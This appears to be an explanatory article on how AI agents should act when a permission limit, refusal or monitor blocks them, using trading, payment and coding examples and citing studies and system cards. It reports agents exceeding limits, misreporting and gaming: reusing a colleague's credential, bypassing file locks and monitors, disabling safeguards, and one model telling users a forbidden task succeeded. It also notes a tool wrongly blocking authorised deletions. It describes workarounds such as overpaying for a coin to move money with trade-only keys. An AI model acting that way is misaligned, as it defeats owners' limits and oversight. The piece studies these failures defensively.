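In the United States, a similar manoeuvre with cash is a crime called structuring. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, and nobody may split a transaction to avoid the report, even if they earned the money honestly. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler who owed a casino $160,000 had gone from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew this was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement the same year.

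Whether the deposits are a crime still depends on the person's purpose. A shopkeeper can legally deposit each day's takings of $6,000, but it is a crime to split $12,000 into two deposits of $6,000 to avoid the report.

Splitting an order to stay under an owner's cap isn't a crime, but it still helps to consider why the owner set the cap. Traders often split large orders because small ones move the price less. Splitting serves the owner's purpose if they set the $500 cap for that reason, but defeats it if they set the cap to catch mistakes. An agent that is splitting a trade only because the exchange refused it whole should therefore ask first. The owner could also settle the matter in advance with an instruction such as "you may split orders if the day's total stays below $1,000".

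Buying $500 of bitcoin and stopping there would respect the cap and bring bitcoin up to 57% of the account, but it would not be the trade the owner asked for. The difference matters little when rebalancing. When paying a supplier, though, sending half the money may be worse than sending none if the supplier keeps the deposit and cancels the order.

Banks and exchanges can make splitting pointless by counting the pieces together. American banks must treat several cash deposits as one if they know that the same person made them on the same day. Kraken applies a rate limit to the combined activity of a customer's main account and all its sub-accounts, so a program can't avoid that limit by spreading its orders among them.

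### Other keys and other routes

Kraken's advice for a "Permission denied" error is to add the missing permission or "use a different key that has it". This is sensible for a developer who owns the account, but an AI agent that looks up the error may take the advice as meant for itself. Suppose the owner's computer also holds a withdrawal key for the program that moves each month's profits to a private wallet. If the rebalancing agent uses that key, it gains the one power the owner deliberately withheld. The exchange's records will also show the wrong program making the request, which makes any later mistake harder to trace.

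*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes a simulation in which a user asked a coding agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro to submit some work for review, but the service rejected the user's credential. The agent found a colleague's credential, considered that using it might be risky, and used it anyway. The user objected that the submission would notify the colleague's team and give her credit for the work, and asked whether the agent could withdraw it. The agent withdrew it by using her account again. An agent that has exceeded its authority should also ask before repairing the damage, because the repair may need the same authority it lacked at the start.

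A blocked agent might also be able to get the same result with its own credentials. Suppose an exchange won't let the rebalancing agent send $500 to a supplier. The agent could still pay the supplier by buying a coin from it at an inflated price, a method thieves use to take money with trade-only keys. But wanting to be helpful doesn't give the agent the owner's authority to do this.

*From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a refusal should cover the effect the agent was trying to produce, not only the particular request. This is the right rule for an agent, but the effect has to be defined carefully. If the mail service refuses to send the sales report to Alice's private address, the agent may still send it to her work address, because the owner has put that address on the allowlist. The forbidden effect was the report reaching an unapproved address. If the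 owner had forbidden sharing the report with Alice at all, the agent could not send it to either address.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document about how their models should behave, and both documents cover this situation. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model working with a lot of independence should keep to an agreed scope. In the September 2025 version, that scope includes the intermediate goals the model may pursue, the side effects and costs it may cause, the tools and methods it may use, and the points at which it must stop and ask.

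Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says more about what should happen after a refusal. It lists a denied permission among the obstacles Claude will meet on long tasks. It warns Claude against talking itself into the convenient conclusion that a safeguard doesn't apply, and says that reporting failure is much better than subverting the safeguard. Because waiting for people can take a lot of time, it also asks Claude to look for ways to ask someone a question while continuing other work, and to favour choices that people can easily reverse.

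OpenAI's approach depends on somebody having agreed on a scope, and owners often leave out important limits, such as whose files the agent may delete. Anthropic's approach depends on a model noticing its own motivated reasoning, which is hard even for people. Neither document gives a formula for how long to wait or how much to ask for, so the owner or the company that builds the agent has to decide.

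According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the deployed agent receives a confirmation policy that specifies when it must pause for the user's approval, for example before making purchases or sending certain messages.

### A hedge with one half completed

Stopping is harder when the agent is halfway through a task. Suppose bitcoin futures are trading slightly above the price of bitcoin, and the owner asks the rebalancing agent to profit from the gap by buying some bitcoin and selling futures for the same amount. Once the agent has done both, a change in bitcoin's price barely matters, because a gain on one position offsets a loss on the other. The owner has set a daily limit of $1,200 that counts every order.

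The agent buys $1,000 of bitcoin, raising the account's bitcoin holdings from $6,000 to $7,000. The futures market then halts. The extra $1,000 is now an ordinary bet on bitcoin, so a 10% fall would cost the owner $700 instead of $600. Selling $1,000 of bitcoin would return the account to the owner's usual 60%, but the agent has only $200 left of the day's limit. The cap was meant to contain a faulty agent, but here it prevents a careful agent from fully reversing its purchase.

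The agent should sell back $200 of bitcoin, since it has the authority to do so and this reduces the risk. It should then tell the owner that $800 remains unprotected and ask for permission to sell that amount. It should not sell futures on another coin instead, because the owner never authorised that trade and the other coin might rise while bitcoin falls, so the account could lose on both.

The agent could have avoided all this by planning for a refusal before it started. If the first half of the trade uses x dollars of the daily limit, the agent needs another x either to complete the second half or to undo the first:

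x + x ≤ $1,200, so x ≤ $600

The agent should therefore buy no more than $600 of bitcoin, or a little less in case the price rises before it sells. If the futures market halts, the agent can then sell the bitcoin without asking anyone. If each trade costs 1% of the amount traded, buying and selling the bitcoin costs the owner about $12.

Starting with the futures would also have helped, because the halt would then have stopped the agent before it bought anything. In general, an agent should begin with the half that is more likely to fail, provided it can undo that half if the other fails. The owner can also decide in advance how long the agent should wait for a market to reopen before giving up, because undoing the trade after a two-minute halt wastes $12, while waiting overnight leaves the owner exposed.

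### A limit that is plainly a mistake

Suppose the owner meant to set the cap at $1,200 but typed $12. Bitcoin rises by 10%, and the exchange refuses the agent's $240 sale. A $12 trade can correct a price move of only half a per cent, so the cap makes the job almost impossible. The agent has good reason to think the $12 figure is a typing error.

The agent should still ask the owner. The owner may have lowered the cap on purpose to pause the agent while they think, as Coinbase customers can by setting a limit to zero. An attacker could also plant text to convince the agent that a limit is a mistake. And waiting would do little harm, because bitcoin makes up 62% of the account instead of 60%. The agent can tell the owner that the cap is $12 and the sale needs $240, and ask whether they meant $1,200.

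Obeying a mistaken limit is reasonable only if somebody can correct it. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents involving coding agents, found three cases in which software blocked an action that the user had clearly authorised and left no way forward. In one, the user had given OpenAI's Codex full access and turned off approvals, but Codex still blocked the deletion of specific files and folders that the user had checked and authorised, explaining only that it was "blocked by policy". Users who run into this often enough will look for software with fewer limits. A refusal should therefore identify the limit and the person who can change it.

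An agent should show the same restraint when a permission allows more than the owner intended. If the owner tells the agent to place no order above $500 but accidentally sets the exchange's limit at $5,000, the agent should keep to $500 and tell the owner about the discrepancy.

### An absent owner and a deadline

Suppose an electricity bill of £130 is due at midnight, but the owner's consent allows the agent to pay only £100 a month, and the owner is on a plane. The agent can message the owner, contact anyone the owner has named as a substitute, and ask the supplier for another day. If none of this works, it should let the deadline pass, even though this means a £15 late fee.

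An agent should stop at the limit even though nearly every owner would rather pay the bill in a single case, because a habit of overriding limits in emergencies can lose more money than it saves. Suppose an agent overrides its limit 100 times. In 99 cases the emergency is genuine and the agent saves £15 each time, or £1,485 in total. In the other case a fraudster has invented the emergency and the agent sends them £2,000, which leaves the owner £515 worse off. Fraudsters routinely invent deadlines because urgency makes people skip checks.

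Human agents have a little more freedom. Under the older *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), if something unforeseen happened that the instructions didn't cover, an agent who couldn't reach the principal could do what seemed reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss. In the English case *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), nobody came to collect a horse from a station, so the railway company stabled it, and the court made the owner repay the cost. But nobody had told the railway not to spend money on stables, whereas the electricity customer's instructions do cover the payment, because the customer consented to £100.

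An AI agent can use the same freedom within the permissions it already has. If a runaway program on a test server is adding charges at three in the morning, the consultancy's agent can switch the server off, because the owner allows it to and anyone can switch the server back on.

For important deadlines, the owner should grant emergency powers before leaving. They could name a second person who can approve payments, or set up a separate consent with a higher cap for the electricity company. A trading agent could have a standing instruction to cancel orders and reduce borrowing if it can't reach the owner, but never to open a new position.

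### How agents behave when blocked

OpenAI tested its models on several tasks that begin just after a refusal. In one set, a second model that checks Codex's actions has just rejected an action as unsafe, with instructions not to try anything similar. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs, mostly by sending a similar command again. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did not try to get around it in any run.

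The models did worse when the working environment blocked them, for example with an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to complete the task in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Agents therefore seem to stop more reliably when a message tells them to than when they have to infer it from an error, although the tasks differed between the two tests. OpenAI notes that most of these situations had low stakes and that it ran the tests without its product safeguards.

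OpenAI also put the models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% for the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 6.8% for the newer one, GPT-6 Astra. When the models could see the confirmation policy, which contains written rules about when to ask, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%.

To estimate behaviour in ordinary use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitoring program flagged serious misconduct in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra used a service's secret credential without asking, changed a safeguard so that it could install unreviewed code, and made changes directly in a database after the normal route had refused access. When a user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing tests, Astra gave the helper every available power and switched off its approvals, instead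 of asking for the narrowest authority. In 9.6% of runs, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be being tested, compared with 2.8% for the older Sol, so part of Astra's better behaviour may come from suspecting that someone was watching.

Lim and Neo avoided some of that problem by starting from 100 real coding sessions and having a language model play the user from a certain point on. They ran 900 such tests on three models. When an agent needed to edit a file the system had locked, it got around the lock in 87% to 94% of runs, depending on the model. Agents used a colleague's credentials much less often, in 1% to 6% of runs, although in some runs they never came across the credentials.

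An agent can mistake a locked file for an ordinary fault, so the researchers repeated that test with a written rule that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed the lock, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 runs. In one of those runs, it acknowledged the rule and then concluded that it needed to work around it. Owners may do better to tell the agent what to do instead, such as stop and report the locked file, because stopping then counts as doing the job.

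Anthropic reports that, while monitoring internal use, it found Claude Opus 5 occasionally trying to get around network restrictions or safety filters, and more rarely trying to access a service it wasn't authorised to use. These attempts made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model made them to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic gave the same upper limit and explanation for problem behaviour in Claude Mythos 5.1.

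These figures are consistent with the much higher rates in tests, because the tests put a barrier in front of the agent every time, while most of the responses counted here never meet one. If one response in 1,000 met a barrier and the model tried to get round it in a tenth of those cases, the overall rate would be 0.01%.

Blocked agents also tend to keep going when they should give up. *Permission Denied* compared 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, with and without the limits its test framework enforces. The agents learned about the limits only from the errors they ran into. On the 82 tasks that were still possible under the strictest limits, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, but the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. In most of the extra failures, the agent ran out of time or produced a wrong answer.

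Agents could legitimately look for another method in those 82 tasks, because the limits blocked certain methods but still allowed the result. The other seven tasks had become impossible, so continuing to try could only waste money. Across all 89 tasks, the limits raised costs by 16% to 167%, depending on the agent. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 blocked attempts. A rule to stop and report after the second or third identical refusal would save much of the added cost.

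Lian and colleagues tested how the wording of an error message affects what a model does next. They ran nine low-cost models through 43 simulated situations in which the first tool failed and a second could produce the same result. The error message described the failure either as a technical fault or as a refusal under the organisation's policy. All nine models turned to the second tool less often after a refusal (3% to 30% of runs) than after a fault (17% to 67%), so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

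The researchers then added to the refusal one sentence of the recovery advice that developers commonly write to help an agent get past a broken tool. Seven of the nine models produced the forbidden result in 46% to 100% of runs. The two that resisted the advice were also the worst at recovering from genuine faults. In a smaller test with real software, one model produced the forbidden result in nine runs out of ten, and each time it told the user that the task had succeeded and did not mention the refusal.

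Kraken's tip about using a different key is similar advice, so documentation written for human developers may need changing before agents read it. Lian and colleagues tested an equivalent change on four models. Removing the advice from refusal messages, but leaving it in fault messages, cut the rate of forbidden results in high-risk situations from 63% to 18%. The rate fell to zero when the software running the agent also recorded each refused action and blocked other routes to the same result. The agents still recovered from 82% of faults, compared with 83% before.
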